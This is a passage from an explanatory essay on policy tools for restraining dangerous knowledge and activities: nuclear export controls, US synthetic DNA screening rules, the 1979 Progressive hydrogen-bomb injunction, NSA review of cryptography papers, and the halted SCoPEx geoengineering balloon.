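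Politics also weakened the rules. In 2008, under heavy American pressure, the group exempted India from the requirement for full inspections, even though the group was formed in response to India's nuclear test. Supporters argued that the deal would put more of India's civilian reactors under inspection. Critics replied that it rewarded a country for building weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Participation in the group is voluntary, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) points out, and its 48 governments apply the guidelines through their own export laws, so the group had no means of overruling its most powerful member.

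Even so, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have built a first nuclear weapon since 1974, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Export controls can't fully explain why so few did, since many countries had allies to protect them, had joined the treaty or never wanted a bomb. The more modest case for the group is that it made the work slower and more expensive. Pakistan had to assemble an enrichment industry piece by piece instead of buying a finished plant, which gave other governments years to notice and respond, though they failed to stop the program.

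### Synthetic DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send over the internet. Researchers use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. In 2002 microbiologists used synthetic DNA to build poliovirus from its published sequence, so obtaining a virus no longer always required a sample of it. IFP estimates that the materials cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 now.

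Screening has two parts. The company compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and it checks that the customer is a real person with a legitimate reason to want it. Screening began voluntarily. A reporter for *The Guardian* managed to order a piece of smallpox DNA in 2006, and three years later five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by EBRC, a US network of biological engineers. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

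Under voluntary screening, a company that screened paid for the checks, sometimes annoyed its customers, and could lose business to competitors that didn't screen, while the benefit went to the public. IFP concludes that two decades of promoting voluntary measures did not produce enough screening, or good enough screening.

OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office, therefore used federal funding as a second chokepoint. It told scientists with federal life-science grants to buy only from companies that screened, rather than requiring the companies to screen. The first stage, due in April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. The second, due in October 2026, would have lowered the limit to 50 and added other checks. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied, and IFP reports that later tests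 found some of them screening poorly.

Nine days after the first stage was due, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and add penalties, and called for a plan to extend screening to research without federal funding. The 90 days ran out in August 2025 with no replacement. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey wrote in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) that the order had countermanded the funding requirement and left the next steps uncertain.

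The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, describes the main changes:

- Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more.
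- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, will verify the screening tools and test suppliers instead of relying on their word.
- Screeners must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
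- A violation can cost a researcher current funding and up to five years of eligibility for more, and it can count against the whole institution.

These rules improve detection more than they reduce the supply of substitutes. They do not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, or the suppliers that serve only them. Wang Fang (王方, 2026) relays the reactions of three American specialists in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder and hoped that suppliers would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves older benchtop machines in use and does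 not address other ways of altering DNA.

#### Beyond federally funded science

American buyers give the policy some reach abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign companies would have to meet American rules to sell to those customers, so a requirement covering the whole US market might affect roughly half of global orders. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

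How manageable the number of DNA suppliers looks depends on which ones are counted. IFP estimates that about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, with about 70% of them in China, the United States and the European Union. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known DNA suppliers, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. The totals probably differ because many more companies make short pieces than whole genes. China has the most gene-length suppliers but no national screening policy, though some of its largest companies belong to the voluntary consortium.

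IFP argues that screening does not need to cover every supplier. It worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande on a model that estimates the probability that a would-be attacker will give up beforehand, choose a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, be reported, or try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can easily go elsewhere. The benefit rises quickly beyond 50% to 60%, and IFP set a target of more than 80% by 2030.

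Part of that benefit comes from uncertainty. The paper compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a car thief runs the risk with every theft, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. The paper also warns against publishing lists of companies that screen, since these would reveal by omission which ones don't. That advice is hard to reconcile with a rule that sends grant holders to certified suppliers, because grant holders have to know which suppliers are certified.

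A law covering every supplier would remove most of that difficulty within the United States. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with leaders of American DNA companies, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen have an interest in making their competitors pay for it too. Mehta and Hopkins support regulation but caution that it can entrench large companies, which find compliance easier. The House has its own bill, and neither bill had become law by mid-November.

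The cost to honest researchers seems small. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, against a typical gene order of $70 to $210. It also cites British research that estimated a benefit of £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. That estimate depends on how likely one thinks a synthetic pandemic is, and no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

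Technology is also making the input easier to replace and the orders harder to judge. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, published the day after the new policy came out, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) conceded on behalf of Sentinel Bio that gene-length screening was no longer enough by itself because methods of assembling DNA had improved. They also conceded that AI agents might defeat many current procedures unless suppliers update them. Sentinel is paying for better screening and has begun work on other chokepoints, including contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues say they would give DNA screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust enough.

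## Stopping publication: the Progressive hydrogen bomb case, 1979

Unlike export controls and DNA screening, limits on publication restrict the text itself. The most forceful kind in American law is prior restraint, a court order that forbids publication before it happens. Courts hardly ever grant one, but in March 1979 a federal judge in Milwaukee did so at the US government's request. The order barred *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, after which the magazine printed the article unaltered.

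### How an outsider worked it out

Howard Morland, who wrote the article, was a former Air Force pilot who wanted the United States to give up nuclear weapons. In 1978 he was lecturing to opponents of nuclear power and wanted a model of a warhead to show them. The physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found the first workable design for a hydrogen bomb in 1951, and the government had kept its central idea secret ever since.

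In a talk to a law school symposium, Morland (2005) describes how he looked for the secret. He asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anyone knew it, and a student gave a partly correct answer. He compared the drawings in two household encyclopedias. He interviewed five prominent people in the field, each of whom either did not know the secret or would not help. He also toured six of the seven factories that made bomb components, on a travel allowance of $500. According to Lueders, in *The H-Bomb Case Revisited*, the magazine's managing editor, Sam Day, had asked an Energy Department official for the tours over a beer, and the official agreed.

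Morland worked out the bomb's design at Los Alamos in November 1978, when a veteran of the Manhattan Project made a remark about one of the encyclopedia drawings. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported the government's later argument that Morland could have written accurately only with significant guidance from someone with access to classified material. Morland's own story supports this a little, since he relied so much on that one remark. But he had no security clearance, no secret documents and little scientific training, and anyone else could have asked for the same interview.

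### From a telephone call to an injunction

Day sent the finished article to the Energy Department on 27 February 1979 and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. The findings of fact in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, give the dates of what followed. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned to say the article contained secret data. The next day officials visited and offered to help rewrite the secret parts so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer refused the offer and said the magazine would publish the article unless a court stopped it.

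The government sued on 8 March. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order, which barred publication until a fuller hearing. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, complained that Warren issued the order without reading the manuscript.

At the hearing on 26 March, Warren proposed to both sides that a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a respected lawyer or retired judge spend ten days trying to settle which passages to cut. The news agency report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* describes this as a last-minute plea for voluntary censorship. The proposal failed, and Warren then issued a preliminary injunction, which would keep the ban in force until the case ended.

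Much of the press was uneasy about the magazine's stand. *The Washington Post*, which had fought the government over secret documents eight years before, urged the editors to delete the disputed passages. Others, including *The New York Times*, supported the magazine in court. Knoll recalls that even people who thought the government was wrong begged him not to fight, because they feared a ruling that would weaken press freedom.

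### Secret from birth

The case set the First Amendment against the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the First Amendment, a court must start from a heavy presumption that any prior restraint is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had allowed for rare exceptions in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), such as blocking publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam. Two justices in the majority would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

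The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Anyone who discloses restricted data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation commits a crime. The government can also ask a court to prevent the disclosure.

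Ordinarily, information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it, but information covered by "all data" needs no such decision. A physicist who worked out a weapon principle at home would possess a government secret as soon as the idea was complete. Lawyers call this information "born secret" or "born classified". The lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979), published three days before the hearing, that on this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

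The theory also weakened Morland's best defence, that he had used open sources. The government admitted that some of the article's content was public, but argued that public facts could still become secret when somebody selected the right ones and combined them.

### Weighing a free press against nuclear war

The article contained ideas that Warren could not find in the public literature. He was impressed by a sworn statement to the same effect from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. As he put it, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." A country would still need advanced industry and a group of able scientists.

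He was concerned that the article might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid blind alleys. As an example, he cited the French physicists who left an elementary idea out of their equation for a chain reaction in the late 1930s. No other nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year. He also pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test.

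He gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. Those documents dealt with events at least three years old, the government had shown little harm beyond possible embarrassment, and this time Congress had passed a specific statute. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, but that mistake could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

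The stronger part of this argument is that a court can lift an injunction later but can't undo publication. But the comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was to do harm, and without that, a judge who gives enough weight to annihilation can justify censoring almost anything remotely connected with it. For the article to lead to a nuclear war, a country with fission bombs would have had to want hydrogen bombs, lack this idea, save time by reading about it and then use the result. Warren mostly wrote about what publication "could" do, although the test he applied requires direct and immediate harm.

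### How the injunction failed

The lawsuit prompted other people to look for information about the bomb. On 30 April and 1 May the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed articles on the bomb by Joe Manning, a reporter who said he had found his material on library shelves. Later in May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the editors, found a weapons laboratory's report on an open shelf at the Los Alamos library and mailed copies to newspapers. The government conceded that it had declassified this report and a second one by mistake. Both sides agreed that the second report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret.

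The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. On 15 June he refused, in a ruling that Knoll was not allowed to read. Following an earlier appeals court decision, he held that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure, and that an accidental declassification does not count. Warren admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the data. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as speculation, because they mentioned some of the right ideas without establishing that they were right.

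This makes some sense as law, since otherwise one clerk's mistake could permanently end a secret's legal protection. It makes much less sense as a way to keep knowledge from a foreign weapons laboratory, because a spy could use the report even if it had been shelved by mistake.

In June, one appeals judge partly refused a request to speed up the appeal (U.S. Supreme Court, 1979), and three judges in Chicago did not hear it until 13 September. By then Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had written an 18-page letter about the case to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to several newspapers. On Saturday 15 September, the government obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. On Sunday, the Madison *Press Connection*, which was under no such order, printed the letter with a diagram.

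The government dropped both cases on Monday. A Justice Department spokesman said that the letter had exposed the three concepts the government was trying to protect, according to the wire report in The Daily Collegian, *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). On Tuesday the *Chicago Tribune* printed the whole letter.

People disagreed about how accurate Hansen's letter was. Officials told reporters that it was more accurate than Morland's article. Morland lists several basic errors in the letter and thinks the government used it as an excuse. Robert Gillette, who reported on the letter that week, wrote that it appeared to go far beyond earlier public disclosures but gave few engineering details.

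The timing supports Morland's suspicion. Knoll expected the appeals judges to rule within days or weeks. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *From classified to commonplace* that the government backed down when it looked as if it might lose. Dropping the case allowed the article to be published but left the statute in force. The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and the magazine ran the article as its November cover story.

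### What no court decided

The magazine's lawyers tried to keep the appeal alive after the government dropped its case. They argued that officials could avoid review for ever by dropping each case once the restricted text had appeared elsewhere, while the next publisher would also lose months of free speech. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal, and *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only the dismissal.

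So no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own work secret from the moment it is created, or whether the Act is too vague to enforce against the press. Nor did any court rule on the government's argument on appeal that the First Amendment does not protect "technical" information at all. If a court accepted that argument, the government could use it against publications on many subjects besides bombs.

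Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classification. Since a trial judge's ruling on a preliminary injunction does not bind other courts, that can only mean that later judges may borrow Warren's reasoning.

The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry when it dropped the suits but prosecuted no one. Some of its own lawyers thought any case would be flawed, because the government had already accidentally released many of the same secrets. The government still had the power to classify private work. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) dates the most recent use of that power to 2001 and calls the policy constitutionally questionable. Officials have since been more cautious. When a physicist published a memoir of his work on the hydrogen bomb in 2015, the Energy Department objected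 to parts of it but did not try to compel changes or block the book, according to History News Network.

### Was there still a secret to protect?

Bill Lueders, who later edited The Progressive, argues in *Do You Want to Know a Secret* (The Bulwark, 2023) that the secret was never well kept, because a man with no scientific training uncovered it and others soon did the same. Knoll counted more than twenty-five publications and broadcasts in the court record that had stated at least one of the three concepts.

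Some capable people had nevertheless failed to discover the secret. George Rathjens, a professor at MIT, had for years challenged his graduate students to work it out, and none had succeeded. Morland needed about a year and still got parts of it wrong. Manning and Hansen were quicker, but they started knowing that an amateur had managed it. In early 1979 a casual inquirer would probably still have failed. There was much less reason to think that a government with a weapons laboratory and several years to work on the problem would fail.

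There is better evidence that the suit itself gave the secret away. Without it, readers of a small magazine would have seen one more amateur theory with mistakes in it. By suing, the government told everyone that this theory was close to the truth. In his June ruling, Warren quoted the point that the public treats rumours as uncertain but believes officials who are in a position to know. He used it to play down what the newspapers had printed, but it applies just as well to the lawsuit.

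The court papers made the secret harder to keep. In a secret brief, a defence lawyer reduced the dispute to three concepts, and the Energy Department's classification specialist replied with his own list, which Morland considers vaguer and therefore more accurate. Morland read censored versions of these papers after the case ended. The papers and the tips he had received during the case, including an anonymous envelope from a naval laboratory, allowed him to correct his article, and the magazine printed a full page of corrections a month after the original. Energy Department officials also thought they recognised language from their secret filings in Hansen's letter, although the magazine's lawyers denied breaking the court's rules. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it. By Morland's account, the attempt at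 least helped him to correct what he had published.

The disclosure may not have done any harm. Wellerstein argues that the real obstacles to building a hydrogen bomb were know-how, materials and industry, as they had been for fission bombs, and that a country needed fission bombs first. He notes that no new country developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. India claimed to have tested one in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, long after the article was published.

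American history gives Warren some support, though. Teller spent most of a decade on designs that could not work, but after he and Ulam found the right idea in early 1951, a successful test followed in 1952. A country that already has fission bombs and a good laboratory may lack only that idea. Very few countries without a hydrogen bomb were in that position in 1979.

The article's benefits are also disputed. Morland believes it helped activists identify the companies behind the bomb and drive them out of the business within a few years. Wellerstein cites a former official of the US arms control agency who thought it increased neither public scrutiny nor pressure for arms control. The journalists were bored when Morland explained the secret at a press conference.

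### Asking cryptographers instead of suing them

The Federation of American Scientists had told Warren that a courtroom was a poor place to settle such conflicts. It warned that other fields, perhaps recombinant DNA, might one day produce results too dangerous to print. The question of whether results were too dangerous to publish did arise in biology with the bird flu papers of 2012, but it arose earlier in cryptography, the science of codes, where the government tried persuasion.

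In the mid-1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful new encryption methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, feared that foreign governments would adopt them. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, but lifted the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an understanding with the universities. The American Council on Education set up a study group, which proposed in 1981 that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

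Some authors sent their papers to the NSA during the 1980s, and it seldom objected. But the arrangement was voluntary. Researchers in other countries had never agreed to it, and as the field grew, more American authors ignored it too. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. In the 1990s the government's main fight was over exports of encryption software.

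A private request has a clear advantage over a lawsuit because it doesn't publicly identify which paper deserves attention. The NSA also faced a harder task than the Energy Department. Using a cipher doesn't require plutonium or heavy industry, so a lack of either wouldn't slow readers once a paper was published.

### Signs that an information limit is past saving

Independent rediscovery is probably the best sign that others could find a secret too. One outsider who finds it may have been lucky or had help, but once a second and a third find it from different sources, the next person needs little more than curiosity. Rediscoveries that follow a public fight, as Manning's and Hansen's did, are weaker evidence.

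Another sign is that copies have been kept where nobody recorded who read them. Los Alamos took the reports off its shelves as soon as it discovered the error, but nobody could find out who had already seen them.

Restraint also depends on how many people hold the information and how many of them an order or a promise can bind. The government restrained two publications, but within a day a third, the *Press Connection*, published the information. Voluntary review had the same weakness because it did not cover foreign researchers.

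Officials should also consider what enforcement would reveal. If several versions are in circulation and only one is right, readers can infer from a lawsuit over that one which to trust, so silence may protect more of the secret than a court order would.

The last sign is that the people the limit is meant to stop already have the information, or could work it out with resources they would need anyway. The limit may still keep the public from reading something, but it does little to reduce the danger. People who want restraint would do better to look for a chokepoint.

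## Stopping a single experiment: the SCoPEx balloon

An outdoor experiment, unlike a magazine article, needs a site, and whoever controls the site can block it. The best-known example is SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, which the physicist David Keith and the atmospheric chemist Frank Keutsch planned at Harvard University. Harvard researchers proposed it in 2014 and abandoned it ten years later without ever flying the balloon.

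### What the balloon was for

Most of what scientists know about solar geoengineering comes from computer models, whose accuracy depends on the measurements behind them. SCoPEx was meant to measure how particles released into the stratosphere spread, interact with one another and react with the air around them, because these processes were still highly uncertain in the models. Keutsch told Borel and Rothschild (2025), who host a podcast for Undark magazine, to imagine a drop of ink in an Olympic swimming pool. The main question was how the ink spreads, and whether it does so evenly.

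According to the Keutsch Group's website, a balloon would carry about 600 kg of equipment to a height of roughly 20 kilometres. Propellers adapted from airboats would push it along and leave a wake of well-mixed air about a kilometre long and a hundred metres wide. The team would release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material into the wake, then steer the instruments back through it at walking pace to measure the particles, chemistry and scattered light. The team hoped to follow the same patch of air for more than 24 hours, which it could not have done from an aircraft.

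The team would first have released calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone. Sulphate, the usual candidate for cooling the planet, destroys ozone and heats the stratosphere. Laboratory work suggested that calcium carbonate would do less of both, but the stratosphere contains none naturally, so nobody could be sure how it would react there. The team might later have released sulphate, but less than an airliner emits in a minute. The smaller of Crutzen's two schemes would need about a billion times as much material in the stratosphere, by weight, as the largest SCoPEx release.

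Almost nobody argued that releasing 2 kilograms of chalk dust would hurt anyone. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a planetary physicist at Oxford and a leading opponent, told Borel and Rothschild that the physical hazard was not the main issue. He thought the experiment was too small to show the effects of full-scale use, but that such work develops equipment that makes full-scale use easier. He also objected that there was no authority to decide which releases were allowable.

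Keutsch replied that his equipment would not have been useful at scale, although he conceded that other teams' nozzles might be. His group said it had chosen a balloon partly because anyone who deployed the technology would probably use aircraft. Key members of the team also promised not to file patents. Neither these assurances nor a safety review could satisfy someone who objected to where the research might lead.

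### The flight from Kiruna

The team first hoped to fly from the American Southwest. The Indigenous Environmental Network (2024), a campaign group, says that Indigenous opposition around Tucson, Arizona, stopped the flights there. Gelles (2024), in *This Scientist Has a Risky Plan to Cool Earth. There’s Growing Interest*, gives a different order of events, in which Keith could not find a company to launch the balloon in 2018 and objections came when details of the plan became public. A later agreement with Raven Aerostar, an American operator, failed because the company could no longer obtain launch services. The Arizona case is therefore weak evidence that local opposition can stop a flight.

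In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on whether the experiment could proceed and under what conditions. The university's leaders would make the decision.

The team then arranged for the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation to launch the balloon in June 2021 from its base near Kiruna, in the Swedish Arctic. The team wanted to test the propellers, winch, power, navigation and communications first, so the balloon would have carried no particles and no device for releasing them. According to Keutsch Group statements, the researchers asked the committee for a yes or no by 15 February 2021.

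Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-western Russia. Dunleavy (2021) reported in *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* that the researchers and the committee had planned to consult the public only when flights with particles began. So the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations across the region, first heard of the flight that February from the Indigenous Environmental Network and another campaign group, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the Council's intervention.

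The Council's open letter, dated 24 February, went to the committee, the space corporation and the Swedish government. Three Swedish environmental groups also signed it. The signatories complained that nobody had consulted the Saami and that the committee consisted almost entirely of people from the United States. They also rejected the research itself. They wrote that solar geoengineering could be catastrophic if interrupted and could weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that there were therefore "no acceptable reasons" for allowing SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else.

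Keith said that the team had in fact consulted Swedish researchers and the government. The team offered the Council a meeting, but the Council refused. Its vice president, Åsa Larsson Blind, accepted that the equipment test carried limited risk. But she said that talks would look like a negotiation in which the tests could go ahead after a few adjustments, and "this is not that kind of issue" (Kahn and Levien, 2021, *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*).

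On 31 March the committee advised the team to suspend the flight until the public in Sweden, including the Saami, had been able to give their views. The space corporation announced the same day that, "in agreement with Harvard", it would not conduct the flight. The committee expected a delay until 2022.

The delay never ended. The Council wrote to Harvard again, this time with 35 other Indigenous groups, and asked it to close the project. Keith left for the University of Chicago in 2023. Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx* says the researchers told the committee that August that they had suspended work, but the committee's closing statement dates the notice to "late 2023". On 18 March 2024 the committee published its final report, and Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment. The university expected to reuse the balloon platform for stratospheric research unrelated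 to geoengineering.

### Why it ended

Opposition stopped the Kiruna flight. The committee gave its advice five weeks after the Saami Council's letter and asked for the consultation that the Council had said was missing. Keith told Frumkin and Peng that critical news coverage and activist pressure had made it hard to continue (*Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*). Pierrehumbert thinks the campaigners Bill McKibben and Greta Thunberg probably had much more influence than he did. But they joined the Council's public webinar in June 2021, after the flight had been called off, so that appearance can only have affected whether the team tried again.

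It is harder to explain why the team did not try again. The team considered a site in the United States, where the Swedish refusal did not apply.

The experiment never flew partly because the review had no set end, so the flight could be delayed indefinitely without anyone rejecting it. The committee made the flight depend on consultation in Sweden but set no firm date and no standard for an acceptable result. The most important people to consult had already declined to discuss anything except whether the research should happen at all.

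In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for part of its life, writes that Harvard created it several years into the project, so it looked like an afterthought. The committee and the researchers also struggled over which of them should lead the consultation, which never took place. Shuchi Talati, a later co-chair, says Harvard had intended the committee for a domestic experiment. She told Gelles that the aftermath of the Swedish cancellation was "the moment of peak chaos", with each side blaming the other.

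Losing the launch company also hurt the project more than it would have hurt a simpler one. The team needed an operator that could lift a heavy payload to a height unusually low for such balloons, from a site with light winds, and bring it down on land. In 2020 it found no American company able to do this by the following summer. A press account reposted on Seenthis lists trouble with balloon companies, the pandemic and slow decisions at Harvard among the causes of several years of delay before the opponents prevailed.

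Keutsch's own explanation was milder. He told E&E News by email that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. He said the field had grown and opened up new opportunities, and that he now had an instrument useful for other work. In 2025 he told Borel and Rothschild that he had no problem at all with Pierrehumbert's campaign. A scientist closing a controversial project has good reason to be tactful, so his silence about the opposition is weak evidence that it didn't influence him. But his reasons are plausible for someone who had lost his main partner and could use the equipment elsewhere without opposition.

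The most likely account combines these explanations. The Saami Council and its allies stopped one flight of a project that was already years late, with no other launch ready and no agreed way to restart. A better-organised team might have flown somewhere else despite the same opposition.

### What the committee recommended

The final report recommended reviewing future experiments for engineering safety, finances, legal compliance, scientific merit and public engagement. It advised researchers to begin that engagement as early as possible and include social scientists. It also advised them not to assume they know what a community will worry about, and to plan how to respond to what they hear.

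The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended that Harvard decide openly what to do next, with "clear criteria and decision points" for any launch. It wanted the researchers to consult local communities before any flight of the platform, even one without particles. It also recommended that Harvard set up oversight again if the university continued solar geoengineering research.

But the committee did not recommend copying its own arrangement. According to *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025), a history of attempts to govern the field, the committee called oversight of one experiment at a time "extremely challenging" and suitable only where no common system exists. Sikina Jinnah, who served on the committee, later argued with other members in *Science* that shared rules, set in advance, would reduce the friction they had met.

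Talati rejects the view that SCoPEx proved such oversight unworkable. She thinks the committee left a model that others can improve. That may be true of its checklists, but SCoPEx provides little evidence of how well they work, because the committee never took an experiment all the way through them.

### Three other outdoor tests

Opponents or officials have stopped other small outdoor tests, with different people holding the power to refuse.

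| Test | What it involved | Who held the veto | Did the work move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, Britain, cancelled 2012 | Spraying a little water from a hose held up by a balloon | The public funders, and the project's leader, who cancelled it | Not directly, though others have since revived the idea of a hose |
| Make Sunsets, Mexico, 2022–2023 | Releasing sulphur dioxide from weather balloons | The Mexican government, within Mexico | Yes, to the United States |
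| Alameda, California, 2024 | Spraying sea salt from a ship's deck | The city council | No known move |

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, had the clear conditions that SCoPEx lacked. Britain's public research councils would release money for the outdoor part only after the team had met five criteria, which covered safety, risk management and legal compliance, clear communication, thought about future uses, and public engagement. An independent panel advised the councils on whether the team had met them. The project's leader cancelled the field test anyway. Jinnah and Dove write that people still debate the reasons, which included concern over a patent involving a member of the team. Researchers can learn from clear criteria what they have to do, but the criteria don't protect a project from a conflict of interest or from a campaign against the whole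 field.

SPICE's opponents prevented a demonstration of the hose but could not make engineers forget the idea. Hyde's 2025 proposal came thirteen years after the cancellation.

Unlike the SCoPEx team, researchers from the University of Washington kept the details of their experiment quiet until it began, to avoid protests. They started the test in April 2024 at Alameda, on San Francisco Bay, to study marine cloud brightening, which means spraying fine sea salt so that low clouds reflect more sunlight. City staff had given permission for the sprayer on the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier, but local officials learned the experiment's full scope only after it began. They paused the work, and the council then rejected it unanimously, as Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports.

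Talati (2025) reports in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that independent studies had found no harm to health or the environment. The secrecy had given the council another reason to refuse. One person at its meeting complained that the organisers had avoided public scrutiny until the scheme was running.

Make Sunsets, a start-up, did not need a university's approval or a rare launch site. In 2022 it released weather balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico. The following January the Mexican government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering, citing the lack of consultation among its reasons. The company said it would stop working in Mexico, and within weeks it was launching balloons from Nevada. It sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. Atmos describes a start-up in that business launching from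 a camper van.

Mexico's announcement succeeded inside Mexico, but it is the clearest case of displacement. A weather balloon and a gas canister fit in a van, so they are easy to move elsewhere. SCoPEx had 600 kg of equipment and a famous university as its sponsor, so its researchers had few places to go and its opponents knew whom to contact.

### The reach of a local veto

A local veto can work quickly and needs no new law. The Saami Council did not control the launch base, and its letter was not legally binding. The Council succeeded because a state-owned company and a university both cared whether people saw the flight as legitimate. Someone who doesn't care about legitimacy can ignore such a letter, and only an authority that can enforce a refusal can stop them.

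The veto also covers only one place, and researchers need only one community to agree. Suppose that each of ten possible sites independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is about 11%, so the researchers would probably find a site. International campaigns improve the opponents' odds by making a refusal at one site more likely to lead to refusals at others. The Indigenous Environmental Network contacted Indigenous groups in Arizona and later alerted the Saami, so a project that moved was likely to meet an informed opponent at the next site.

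Communities can also agree to experiments. Australian researchers tested cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of the local Indigenous organisation, which sent an observer. But it isn't always clear who can give consent. When a company wanted to fertilise the ocean off Haida Gwaii, in western Canada, one of the islands' two Haida band councils approved, but the other did not, and many Haida people rejected the project.

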